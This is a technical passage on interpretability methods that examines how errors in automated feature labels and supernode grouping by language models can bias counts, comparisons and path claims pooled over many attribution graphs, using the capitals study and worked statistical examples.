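- **Spelling.** Acronyms and rhymes depend on letters and sounds, where explainers are more likely to miss the pattern.
- **Unusual senses of a word.** Labels will fit worse on prompts that use a word in an unusual sense, as with "capital".
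- **Abstract features.** In the small comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne, the best label averaged 91.6% for features that fire mostly on one token, and 76.7% for those spread over many. Prompts about named places may therefore get more reliable labels than prompts about abstract relations.

Only the first of these has direct experimental support as a difference between groups of inputs, and Karne's experiment didn't use attribution graphs. The others are reasonable to expect, given how labels fail. Someone comparing American states with foreign countries needs to check labels separately in each group, even if every prompt is in English.

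## Turning labels into findings counted over many graphs

A claim pooled over many graphs adds several more steps between a label and the number a reader sees. The capitals study by Patel and colleagues is good for tracing these steps because they published the full instructions for GPT-5 mini, which does all of their annotation. A researcher may need one to two hours to annotate an attribution graph fully. The study's pipeline annotates a capitals graph for about five cents.

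### From labels to a count

All hundred prompts follow the pattern of the Dallas one, with a state or a country as the intermediate place. For each prompt, the pipeline works like this:

1. It builds an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B and prunes it hard, leaving roughly the 40 to 80 most influential nodes.
2. GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five activating texts and its promoted and suppressed tokens, adding a fragment or two of detail.
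3. GPT-5 mini reads the labels of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named supernodes, leaving out any that don't seem to belong.
4. It goes through the remaining features in batches of up to 50. Normally it adds each one to an existing supernode or leaves it out.
5. It reviews the result, merging or renaming supernodes, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.
6. A program searches the supernode names for the expected state or country, ignoring capital letters and differences in word endings.

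Patel and colleagues then corrected the matches by hand, because string matching can produce false matches, such as "University" with "University of Budapest", and miss real ones, such as "Portuguese" with "Portugal".

After these corrections, 97 graphs had a supernode for the intermediate place. Of the other three, two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had left ungrouped, and one had none. The 95% Wilson interval for 97 out of 100 is about 92% to 99%, but it only accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, and label errors would add more uncertainty.

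Patel and colleagues also checked the graphs unevenly. They looked inside the three without a match, but for the 97 successes they describe checking only the matched names, not the features behind them. Such a review can reclassify failures as successes, but it won't reveal a "Texas" supernode whose features aren't about Texas.

The count doesn't show how often Gemma answers correctly, either. The hundred prompts include some that it gets wrong, and a graph can contain Texas even if Gemma's answer isn't "Austin".

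The grouping instructions limit what else anyone could count in these graphs. GPT-5 mini must drop supernodes with no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning and keep those that name an intermediate step. This makes the graphs readable, but a claim that most supernodes are relevant to the question would be circular, since GPT-5 mini has already removed many irrelevant ones.

### What the supernode scores measure

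To test the grouping, Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs for which Hanna and colleagues had made supernodes by hand. They pruned these graphs less, to about 585 features each, and computed two scores:

- **Feature detection.** A scorer reads a description of the supernode and the labels of ten features, and picks the one feature that belongs to the supernode. Chance is 10%.
- **Text detection.** The scorer reads the description and ten texts, and picks the five that strongly activate the supernode's features. Chance is 50%.

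The wrong options come from features in the same graph that aren't in any supernode.

| Supernodes | Features grouped per graph | Features per supernode | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 33.7 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 26.9 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, top 200 features | 88.5 | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 207.5 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
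| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Feature detection compares labels with other labels. Suppose the explainer wrongly labels an Oklahoma feature "Texas". GPT-5 mini will put it in the "Texas" supernode, another language model call will describe that supernode as being about Texas, and the scorer will easily pick "Texas" out of ten labels. The score would be perfect because the test never checks the label against the texts that activate the feature.

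The automated groups also have an advantage on this test, because GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar labels. People sometimes group features by their edges or their effects, as with the feature that responds to both Jordan and "synergy", so the labels in such a group may look unrelated. On text detection, where similar labels help less, the automated and human groups score about the same.

The rise to 93.4% may be due more to easier wrong options than to better groups. The score hardly changes between the top 50 and the top 200 features, and jumps only when GPT-5 mini has sorted every feature in the graph. Until then, the ungrouped features presumably include many it never considered, some of which would fit a supernode well. Once it has sorted them all, the only ungrouped features are those it rejected, which should be easier to tell apart from real members.

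Neither score tests the names that go into the count. For every supernode, including those made by people, a language model writes a new description from the members' labels, and the scorer uses that description. The scores therefore compare two ways of grouping features. They don't show whether "Texas" is a good name for the supernode in the Dallas graph, or whether people choose better names.

Text detection is stronger evidence because it uses texts on which the features fire. At 82%, the scorer finds about four of the five correct texts, and the wrong texts come from features active on the same prompt, which probably makes them harder to reject than random web pages. But all the texts come from strong activations, and Patel and colleagues don't describe them as separate from the five that the explainer read. The result also depends somewhat on the scorer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the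 scorer, text detection fell to 70.9% for the full automated groups and 72.0% for the human ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the labels in every case, so changing the scorer can't reveal errors in them.

For single features, text detection was 85.4%. In a second test, the scorer received a feature's activating texts and promoted tokens and picked the correct label from ten options 79.9% of the time. Some of the failures may have occurred because a graph can contain several features with nearly the same label. Such mix-ups wouldn't affect a count of graphs that contain a Texas feature, but they would matter to someone who wants to know which Texas feature was active.

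### Could the annotator have supplied "Texas" itself?

GPT-5 mini receives the prompt when it writes the labels, and the prompt plus Gemma's three most likely next tokens each time it groups them. Because it can infer Texas from a prompt that mentions Dallas, it could name a few features about southern states "Texas".

The instructions forbid this. They limit how the explainer may use the prompt and require supernode names to come from the members' labels. But a language model may not follow them, and searching the names for "Texas" doesn't reveal where a name came from. Given the hundred prompts without any features, GPT-5 mini would probably name the right state or country for nearly all of them. That makes 97 less impressive than it would be if the annotator didn't know the answers.

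Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran a baseline of this kind for verbalizers, a related method in which a language model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained for the purpose averaged 0.64, and the ordinary model averaged the same when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the baseline without activations did better, averaging 0.68 against the verbalizer's 0.61.

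In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer different knowledge from the model under study. When the verbalizer knew things that the other model didn't, it made up answers from its own knowledge. These figures show that a correct description can come entirely from the prompt and the describing model's own knowledge. They don't measure leakage in attribution graphs, because feature labels come from texts rather than directly from activations.

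Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 mini wasn't simply filling in the answer. It didn't invent a supernode for the intermediate place in the one capitals graph that had no features for that place. Patel and colleagues also reran the pipeline on Gemma's individual MLP neurons with the same prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode and the neuron graph didn't. An annotator that relied only on the prompt should have produced "Vermont" both times.

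Two cases can't establish how often leakage happens, but a direct test could. GPT-5 mini could annotate the same graphs again, either without the prompt and predictions or with the prompt and predictions from a different graph. If it were told that the Dallas graph's prompt was about Oakland and then named a supernode "California", the name must have come from the substituted prompt. At five cents a graph, rerunning all hundred would cost about $5.

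The pooled share for the neuron graphs also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 mini grouped 21.6% of the neurons and 60.2% of the transcoder features, and Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't have a clean concept. But the neuron graphs had about 148 nodes each and the transcoder graphs about 45, so the neuron figure includes many less influential nodes. On the 15 reference graphs, GPT-5 mini grouped 54% of transcoder features when it received the top 50, and 45% when it received the top 150. The prompts were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that neurons are harder to group by a smaller margin than the gap between 21.6% and 60.2% implies.

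### Suppressing and amplifying the supernodes

Interventions provide the best answer to these doubts. Patel and colleagues either zeroed or doubled the activations of the supernodes for intermediate places. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, both on prompts that Gemma had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The features in these supernodes therefore affect the answer, whether or not their labels are accurate.

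It is less certain that the features in the "Texas" supernode affect the answer by representing the state. Pruning keeps the features with the most influence on the output, so suppressing almost any large group of them would probably make the answer less likely. If several Dallas features had ended up in the "Texas" supernode, suppressing it would still reduce the probability of "Austin". Suppressing other supernodes of similar size and influence would be a useful control.

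The prompts that Gemma got wrong are more informative. The influential features in those graphs mostly supported some other answer, so amplifying an arbitrary group of them probably wouldn't favour the correct capital.

A more specific test replaces one place with another and checks whether the model gives a particular new answer. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues switched on the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports using 45,596 such swaps to check its supernode labels.

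### Why capitals are an easy case

Patel and colleagues also applied the pipeline to about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had found two parallel paths for addition, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Almost none of this appeared in the supernode names. A language model sorted all 1,885 of them:

| What the supernode's name describes | Supernodes | Share |
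|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

In the graphs for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the feature labels include "year digits" and "digits and currency". An explainer could easily produce these labels from five passages of ordinary text, where numbers are often years or prices.

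Yet the supernodes scored well. On 20 of these graphs, feature detection averaged 87%, compared with 66.6% for human-made groups on the reference graphs, and text detection averaged 70%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may still not reveal the mechanism. For example, "year digits" can be a coherent description of features that the model uses to add.

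Someone who counted mechanisms by label would conclude that Gemma has almost none for addition. The labels are the most likely reason for the low count, but Gemma is much smaller than Haiku and may add differently. Its transcoders may also lack the relevant features. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the labels alone.

Prompts about capitals avoid most of these problems. Each intermediate step is a place with a standard name, which the researchers know in advance and a program can search for. Features for Texas tend to fire on text that mentions Texas, so five passages are often enough to label them. The instructions for GPT-5 mini also suit the task, since they favour specific places over general categories, give "say California" as an example of a good name, and mention neighbouring states as worth keeping. A success rate of 97% on such prompts is a poor guide to how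 well the pipeline would handle sarcasm or legal reasoning, where the intermediate concept may have no agreed name.

### Searching a thousand graphs

Researchers can also use the pipeline to look for graphs worth studying. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They chose passages where Gemma's most likely next token was correct, was a content word, and had a probability of at most 0.8. GPT-5.4 then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The ratings narrowed the 1,000 graphs to ten, and the researchers found two of those interesting.

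One graph was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph contains supernodes about rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water, and a longer continuation reads "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of planning. The river features might instead be responding to the passage so far, since roads often follow rivers. Intervening on those features would help to decide between the two explanations. The other graph was for a sentence about a film that won an Academy Award, and had separate supernodes for several award categories.

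Label errors are manageable in a search like this because a person checks whatever it returns. But they may be more common in the graphs the search selects than in the rest, because a wrong label can make a supernode look out of place, and GPT-5.4 gives high ratings to graphs with unexpected concepts.

The search also doesn't measure how common interesting graphs are. It found two in a thousand, but nobody knows how many a reviewer would find among the 990 others. To estimate that, someone would have to review a random sample of the rejected graphs.

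### Sorting features into categories

Another kind of pooled claim compares the shares of features in broad categories. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study what a language model learns when it is trained to reason at length before answering. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained on another model's reasoning. For each layer, they trained a transcoder, which they call an adapter, to produce the difference between the two models' MLP outputs, so its features represent changes that came with the training.

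GPT-5 mini sorted 7,000 of these features, 250 from each layer, using each feature's most promoted tokens and up to ten of its strongest examples. It assigned about 48% to general language, 37% to knowledge of mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% to reasoning. From these results, Hu and colleagues suggest that the training may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning-specific structure, though they call the counts a rough proxy.

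As a sanity check, they ran the same judge on the MLP neurons of both models. It classified 3% of neurons in each model as reasoning-related, a smaller share than among adapter features. This supports the comparison between adapters and neurons, since a judge that ignored the evidence would have produced similar shares for both. It doesn't show that the judge classified any particular feature correctly. The 3% in the base model could be false alarms, or the base model may already have some reasoning-related neurons.

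Hu and colleagues also wrote ordinary descriptions of adapter features with GPT-4o mini and scored them by detection. The scores were 0.82 to 0.84 on the strongest examples, but 0.69 to 0.73 on examples from the whole range of activations. GPT-5 mini saw only the strongest examples when it chose categories, so its choices may not fit a feature's weaker activations. The paper shows random features from each category for readers to inspect, but it doesn't report how often people agreed with the judge.

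The share of reasoning features also depends heavily on how "reasoning" is defined. Under the instructions, the category covers only behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as saying "wait" or checking an earlier step. Words like "therefore" go under language and phrases like "let x be" under domain knowledge, although both are common in reasoned arguments. A judge using a broader definition would surely find more than 8.6%.

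Under a stricter definition, almost no features might count as reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were much more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text, and inserted a few tokens strongly associated with each feature into the ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They examined 248 of the remaining features with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote texts without reasoning that activated a feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

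Those criteria are demanding, because Ma and colleagues count even a small rise in activation as evidence that a feature depends on tokens, and they use whichever of several insertion methods had the strongest effect. They also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. But the result is a good reason to read the 8.6% as a share of features connected with the style of reasoning text. A feature that only promotes "Wait" belongs in that category under Hu and colleagues' definition.

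A small share of features can still have a large effect. Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among their ten most promoted tokens, and 811 that fire mainly at fixed positions in the formatting around the prompt. These two groups make up 2.4% of the adapter's features. Removing them cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, and accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. This finding is more reliable than the category shares because the researchers selected the features without relying on a language model's judgement and measured the effect directly.

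Category counts can have a human check as well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, had GPT-4 sort features into five categories for a comparison with brain recordings. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked samples of 500 features, 100 from each category. Guo and colleagues report 14% disagreement and a kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

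κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. With five equally common categories, p_e is 0.20, so 86% agreement gives (0.86 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 0.83, which is close to the reported value.

The students moved 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called "semantic" into other categories. Errors on this scale would distort a small category more than a large one. If 85% of the adapter features belong under language or domain knowledge, and GPT-5 mini mislabeled 5% of those as reasoning, these errors alone would account for about 4.3 percentage points, or half of the reported 8.6%.

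## How label errors change a pooled result

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how label errors affect a finding pooled over attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* comes closest, with an experiment that suppresses one group of features, amplifies another, and compares automatic groups with human-made and shuffled ones. In the Dallas case study, automatic labels determined the suppressed features in every condition, so only the amplified features differed. A second experiment on four domains varied both the suppressed and amplified features, and its results were in the same direction. These experiments test whether labels pick out features that affect the answer, but they don't show how much label errors would change a count.

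Related work provides evidence that label errors distort later measurements. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and scored the descriptions against automated labels. An analysis of 100 low-scoring cases attributed 43.5% of the errors to poor automated labels and 27% to the trained models, so treating the labels as correct would have underrated the models.

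Simple arithmetic gives the direction and rough size of each effect, but only under assumptions about how the errors arise. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (Cai and O'Connor, 2025) shows that such assumptions can fail. The study used language models to extract club memberships from scanned social registers, as graphs linking people to clubs, and compared the results with reference graphs. The most accurate extractions barely distorted most graph statistics. When the errors were simulated, the usual error models did not reproduce even the general direction of the distortion. Models tailored to the observed errors did better on direction but overestimated the size at least fourfold. The examples that follow use illustrative error rates and equally simple error models.

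### Counts

Let p be the true share of graphs that contain a node for some concept. A procedure that classifies whole graphs by their labels, with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, reports the share

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

where the first term is the real hits and the second the false ones. With Se and Sp both at 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| True share | Reported share | Share of reported hits that are real |
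|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% |

Label errors raise the reported share when the concept is rare and lower it when the concept is common. When the true share is 50%, the two kinds of error cancel, so the reported share is correct even though one graph in ten is counted in the wrong group.

Label errors distort counts of rare concepts most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.9 make the measured share 90% too high. False positives can multiply a small count many times over, while missed cases can lower it by at most the share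 that the labeller misses. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives. Counts of rare mechanisms in attribution graphs have the same problem.

A very high count can fit very different true shares, depending on how often the annotator reports a concept that is absent. Suppose the procedure that found a state or country in 97 of 100 capitals graphs never misses one that is there. If it also reports one in half of the graphs that lack it, the true share is 94%, which hardly changes the finding. But if the annotator fills in the place from the prompt in nine out of ten such graphs, the true share is only 70%. Telling these cases apart would require graphs that shouldn't contain the concept, and a set made up entirely of capitals prompts has few.

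### From nodes to graphs

Se and Sp in this formula describe whole graphs, and an error rate measured on single features can't stand in for them. One mislabelled node anywhere in a graph is enough for a false hit. If each of n unrelated nodes wrongly gets the label "Texas" with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Even an f of 0.002 produces a false hit 11% of the time in a graph with 60 nodes and 69% of the time in one with 585 nodes. Both sizes are realistic, since Patel and colleagues got graphs of about these sizes with pruning thresholds of 0.4 for the capitals prompts and 0.7 for the reference graphs. Keeping false hits below 5% in the larger graph would require an f under about 1 in 11,000.

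Pruning alone can therefore create a difference between two sets of graphs. Using the same threshold for both sets doesn't prevent this, because a threshold on cumulative influence keeps more nodes where influence is spread more evenly. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating diffusion model, reports that graphs for text-stream features started out smaller than graphs for image-stream features but ended up larger after pruning with a threshold of 80%. If one group of graphs averages 300 nodes and another 500, an f of 0.002 gives false hits in 45% of the first group and 63% of the second.

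Prompt length might have a similar effect. Half of the 1,000 Wikipedia prompts that Patel and colleagues used contain an extra sentence before the unfinished one. If the graphs for these longer prompts also have more nodes left after pruning, almost any label will seem more common in them.

Extra nodes also make real concepts harder to miss, because one correct label can be enough to reveal them. Hanna and colleagues' "Texas" supernode for the Dallas prompt has six features. If each has a 60% chance of a correct label, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one label is correct is 99.6%, compared with 60% for a single feature. This matters because feature labels are often poor. In the case study by Kim and colleagues, only 45% to 51% of features fell in the well-explained category, based on experts' judgements.

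A stricter rule that requires at least two nodes with the label lowers the false-hit rate from 11% to under 1% in the 60-node graph, and from 69% to 33% in the 585-node graph. But it would miss every concept represented by only one feature, and two near-duplicate features can easily get the same wrong label. Grouping features into supernodes before counting may give similar protection, since a lone mislabelled feature might not end up in any named group.

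### Differences between groups

If the error rates are the same in two groups of graphs, the reported gap is

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) · (p₁ − p₂)

With Se and Sp at 0.9, the factor is 0.8, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. With Se at 0.7 and Sp at 0.8, the same gap shrinks to 10. To detect a gap half as large with the same confidence, a study needs roughly four times as many graphs. Ratios can shrink even more than gaps. If a concept's true rate is 5% in one group and 1% in the other, the measured rates would be about 14% and 11% with Se and Sp at 0.9.

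Equal error rates can hide a difference between groups, but on average they don't create or reverse one as long as Se + Sp is above 1. Unequal error rates can create or reverse a difference. Suppose that 30% of graphs in both groups contain the concept and Sp is 0.95 in both, but Se is 0.9 for prompts about American states and 0.6 for prompts about foreign countries. The reported shares are then 30.5% for states and 21.5% for countries. If the true share for countries is 40% instead, the reported share is 27%, which is still lower than the 30.5% reported for states.

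More data makes the false gap of 9 points more convincing. With 50 graphs per group, the gap is about as large as its standard error, and a careful researcher would dismiss it as noise. With 500 per group, it is more than three standard errors from zero and looks like a solid finding.

Label errors can create a false difference between groups even when accuracy is high in both. Suppose the true share is 50% in each group and the procedure labels 90% of the graphs correctly in each. If all the errors in the first group are false hits and all those in the second are misses, the reported shares are 60% and 40%. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, make the general point that bias in statistics built on AI-generated labels depends on whether the errors are related to the other variables in the analysis, which accuracy doesn't measure.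 According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), different language models have different patterns of error, so the size and direction of the bias can change with the model used as the annotator.

The most extensive measurements come from the social sciences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) redid 37 text-annotation tasks from published studies with 18 language models, then used the annotations to test 2,361 hypotheses, many about differences between groups. Annotations from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and those from small models did so for half. The annotations hid real effects more often than they produced false ones, as one would expect if errors mostly shrink differences. Even when an effect was correctly identified, its estimated size was often wrong.

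Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. A model's accuracy on the annotation task explained little of the risk of error, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of it. These rates come from regressions on texts such as political manifestos, and the rates for attribution graphs are unknown.

### Comparing graphs with and without a node

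Some claims use the node to explain another outcome, such as a model answering correctly more often when its graph contains the intermediate state. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with the node and 40% without it, a gap of 50 points, and Se and Sp are both 0.9.

| True share of graphs with the node | Accuracy where the label appears | Accuracy where it doesn't | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
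| 80% | 89% | 55% | 33 points |
| 5% | 56% | 40% | 16 points |

When the node is common, most of the error in the pooled result comes from misses, which end up in the small group of graphs without the label. When the node is rare, the error comes from false hits, which make up most of the graphs with the label.

This calculation assumes that the procedure is equally likely to miss any graph with the node. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines what happens when the cases that the labels catch differ from the ones they miss. If misses are random and 3% of cases are real, misses cause half of the bias only when there are about 33 of them for every false positive. In the paper's data on LinkedIn postings, there were only 4 to 15 misses for every false positive, yet misses caused nearly all of the bias because the postings that the labels missed differed from the ones they caught.

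The same could easily happen with attribution graphs, because strong, clear features are probably easier to label. Suppose 60 graphs have a strong Texas supernode, and suppressing it lowers the probability of the right answer by 30 points. Another 40 have a weak one, and suppressing it lowers the probability by 10 points. If the labels identify 90% of the strong supernodes and 40% of the weak ones, the average effect among those identified is about 25 points, compared with 22 among all 100.

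Where string matching missed a suitable supernode, Patel and colleagues restored the graph to the count but left it out of their suppression and amplification results. This probably made little difference, since a spelling mismatch has no obvious connection with a feature's strength. Exclusions due to vague or wrong labels would be more worrying.

### Paths

A claim about a path depends on several labels being right. If a path has three nodes, each with an 80% chance of a correct label, and the errors are independent, all three labels are right 51% of the time (0.8³). So even if every graph contains the path, someone counting by label would find it in only about half of them. Pruned edges would lower that share further.

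If label errors are not independent, the chance that all three labels are correct can range from 40%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 80%, if all three are always wrong together. Errors within a graph probably tend to coincide, since an unusual topic makes every label harder to write, so the true figure may well be above the 51% expected under independence. A step represented by several features also has more than one chance of a correct label.

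Label errors hide long paths more often than short ones, because a path is found only if every node on it is labeled correctly. If labels are right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a three-node path that is present in every graph will be found in 51% of them, and a five-node path in 33%. A study could then conclude that the model uses the shorter route more often when it uses both every time. A difference in label accuracy between two groups also produces a larger difference in how often a path is found. If labels are right 90% of the time in one group and 80% in the other, a three-node path will be found in 73% of the first group's graphs and 51% of the second's.

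False paths are much rarer when label errors are independent. If each of the three nodes has an 11% chance of a false hit, all three false hits occur together in about 1 graph in 700. The main risk is an annotator that has seen the prompt, because it could label every step from the same guess about how the model ought to reason.

### One label in many graphs

A feature usually keeps the same label wherever it appears, so an error in the label recurs in every graph that contains the feature. A large collection of graphs is therefore much less informative about labels than it seems.

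Suppose a count over 1,000 graphs uses 20 features, each in 50 graphs, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent from graph to graph, the share of graphs with a wrong label would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But the 50 graphs that contain a feature all share its label, so the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or 8.9 points. In about one in twelve such studies, seven or more of the 20 labels would be wrong, affecting at least 35% of the graphs. Adding graphs with the same 20 features wouldn't reduce the standard error.

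Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ · (B − 1)

Here B is the number of graphs per feature, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the errors are in graphs that share a feature. The effective sample size is the number of graphs divided by the design effect. If a label is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, ρ is 1, the design effect is 50, and the 1,000 graphs have an effective sample size of 20.

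In practice ρ will be somewhat lower, since a label like "capital (economics)" can fit one prompt and not another. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, the 1,000 graphs are equivalent to 39 independent graphs, and the standard error is still 6.4 points.

Real features don't appear equally often. If one of the 20 is in half of the graphs and the other 19 share the rest equally, the effective number of labels is only 3.8, and the standard error rises to about 21 points. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives some idea of how unevenly features recur. It builds attribution graphs for simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the classifier's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The rest of each graph varied more from prompt to prompt. A pooled claim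 is likely to be about the recurring features, so its accuracy may depend on only a few labels.

How much a label error changes a pooled result depends on the claim. In the capitals study, each prompt has a different state or country as its intermediate step, so a wrong label for a Texas feature affects few other graphs. A count of graphs with a "say a capital" node is more sensitive to label errors, because the same few features could account for that node in all hundred graphs.

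Shared features can even help a comparison between groups. If the same "say a capital" feature is active on prompts about states and countries, a wrong label lowers both counts, so the error largely cancels when one count is subtracted from the other. Errors don't cancel this way when the groups have separate features. Suppose each group's count depends on ten features, and each label again has a 20% chance of being wrong. The difference between the two groups' error rates then has a standard error of 18 points. An explainer that labels both groups' features equally well on average may therefore, by chance, do much worse on one group in a particular study.

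Treating every graph as an independent observation is a form of pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews the usual remedy of computing standard errors by cluster (here, by feature). These standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, finds that accurate confidence intervals for clustered texts need adjustments to both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. Neither adjustment removes bias, so if the labels tend to err in one direction, the interval will be wider but still centered on the wrong value.

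Asking the explainer again doesn't add much information either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same design effect to a language model's repeated judgements of one item. If ρ is 0.6, ten judgements carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Using different explainers may be better, but some features are probably hard for all of them. If three explainers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Egami and Shin warn against treating even a more accurate majority label as error-free in later statistics.

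### Merged and split concepts

The formulas so far assume that a label is either right or wrong. But even if two features have the same label and it is right for both, the pooled claim can still be false.

Suppose mechanism A appears in 70% of graphs in the first group and 10% in the second, while mechanism B appears in 10% of the first and 70% of the second. No graph has both, and the explainer labels the features of both mechanisms "Texas". A count by label finds "Texas" in 80% of graphs in each group. This would support the claim that the model represents Texas equally often in both groups, but it would be wrong to claim that the model does so in the same way. McCann's data on hand-written labels give a sense of how easily different features can get the same label. Of the 106 labels that covered more than one feature, 60 covered features in different layers, which can't be the same feature.

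Merging graphs by label can also produce paths that no single graph contains. For example, "Dallas" might promote a "Texas" feature about sports in some graphs, while a "Texas" feature about politics promotes "say Austin" in others. Treating both features as one node would create a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". Checking that each pooled path occurs in full in at least some individual graphs would catch this error.

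Near-synonyms cause the opposite problem. Suppose that 60% of graphs contain a node for cities, and the explainer labels it "cities" in 25% of graphs, "city names" in 20% and "urban places" in 15%. Another concept, present in 30% of graphs, is always labelled "rivers". Ranking the labels by frequency puts rivers first, although cities are twice as common, and a rule that keeps only labels found in at least 30% of graphs drops cities.

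In the addition graphs that Patel and colleagues annotated, a model gave 191 different names to the 542 supernodes about producing a number. Some of these names probably reflect real differences, such as which digit the features promote, but others may differ only in wording.

Cai and O'Connor found both splitting and merging in the same extracted graphs. In the register for Denver, about two-thirds of the wrong links they examined came from small spelling errors that turned one person or club into two, and another 19% came from treating two as one. Most of their extracted graphs had too many nodes, in one case more than twice the true number. A looser matching rule would correctly match some of the misspelled names but also merge more names that belong to different people or clubs. Matching feature labels has the same trade-off. Treating "cities" and "urban places" as equivalent repairs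 a split, but a rule loose enough to do that may also merge "say a city" with "city".

### Keeping the most striking graphs

In a search for surprising graphs, like the one through Wikipedia passages, even rare label errors can account for most of the results. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 graphs contain a truly unexpected mechanism, and a judge flags 80% of them. Another 49 look unexpected only because of a wrong label, and the judge flags half of those. That gives about 16 real cases and 24 or 25 false ones. Label errors account for about 60% of the flagged graphs but affect only 5% of the whole collection. An error rate measured on a random sample would therefore badly understate the problem among the flagged graphs.

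The scores of selected graphs are also too high on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines it for a selected item as the gap between the item's estimate and its true value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. Leaving out errors shared by all candidates, the expected overstatement of the best of K candidates is

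(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 graphs, κ_K is about 3.2. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and half of their variance is noise, the top graph's score is about 2.4 points too high on average. Part of the noise will come from labels, and scoring the same labels again with a fresh judge won't remove that part.

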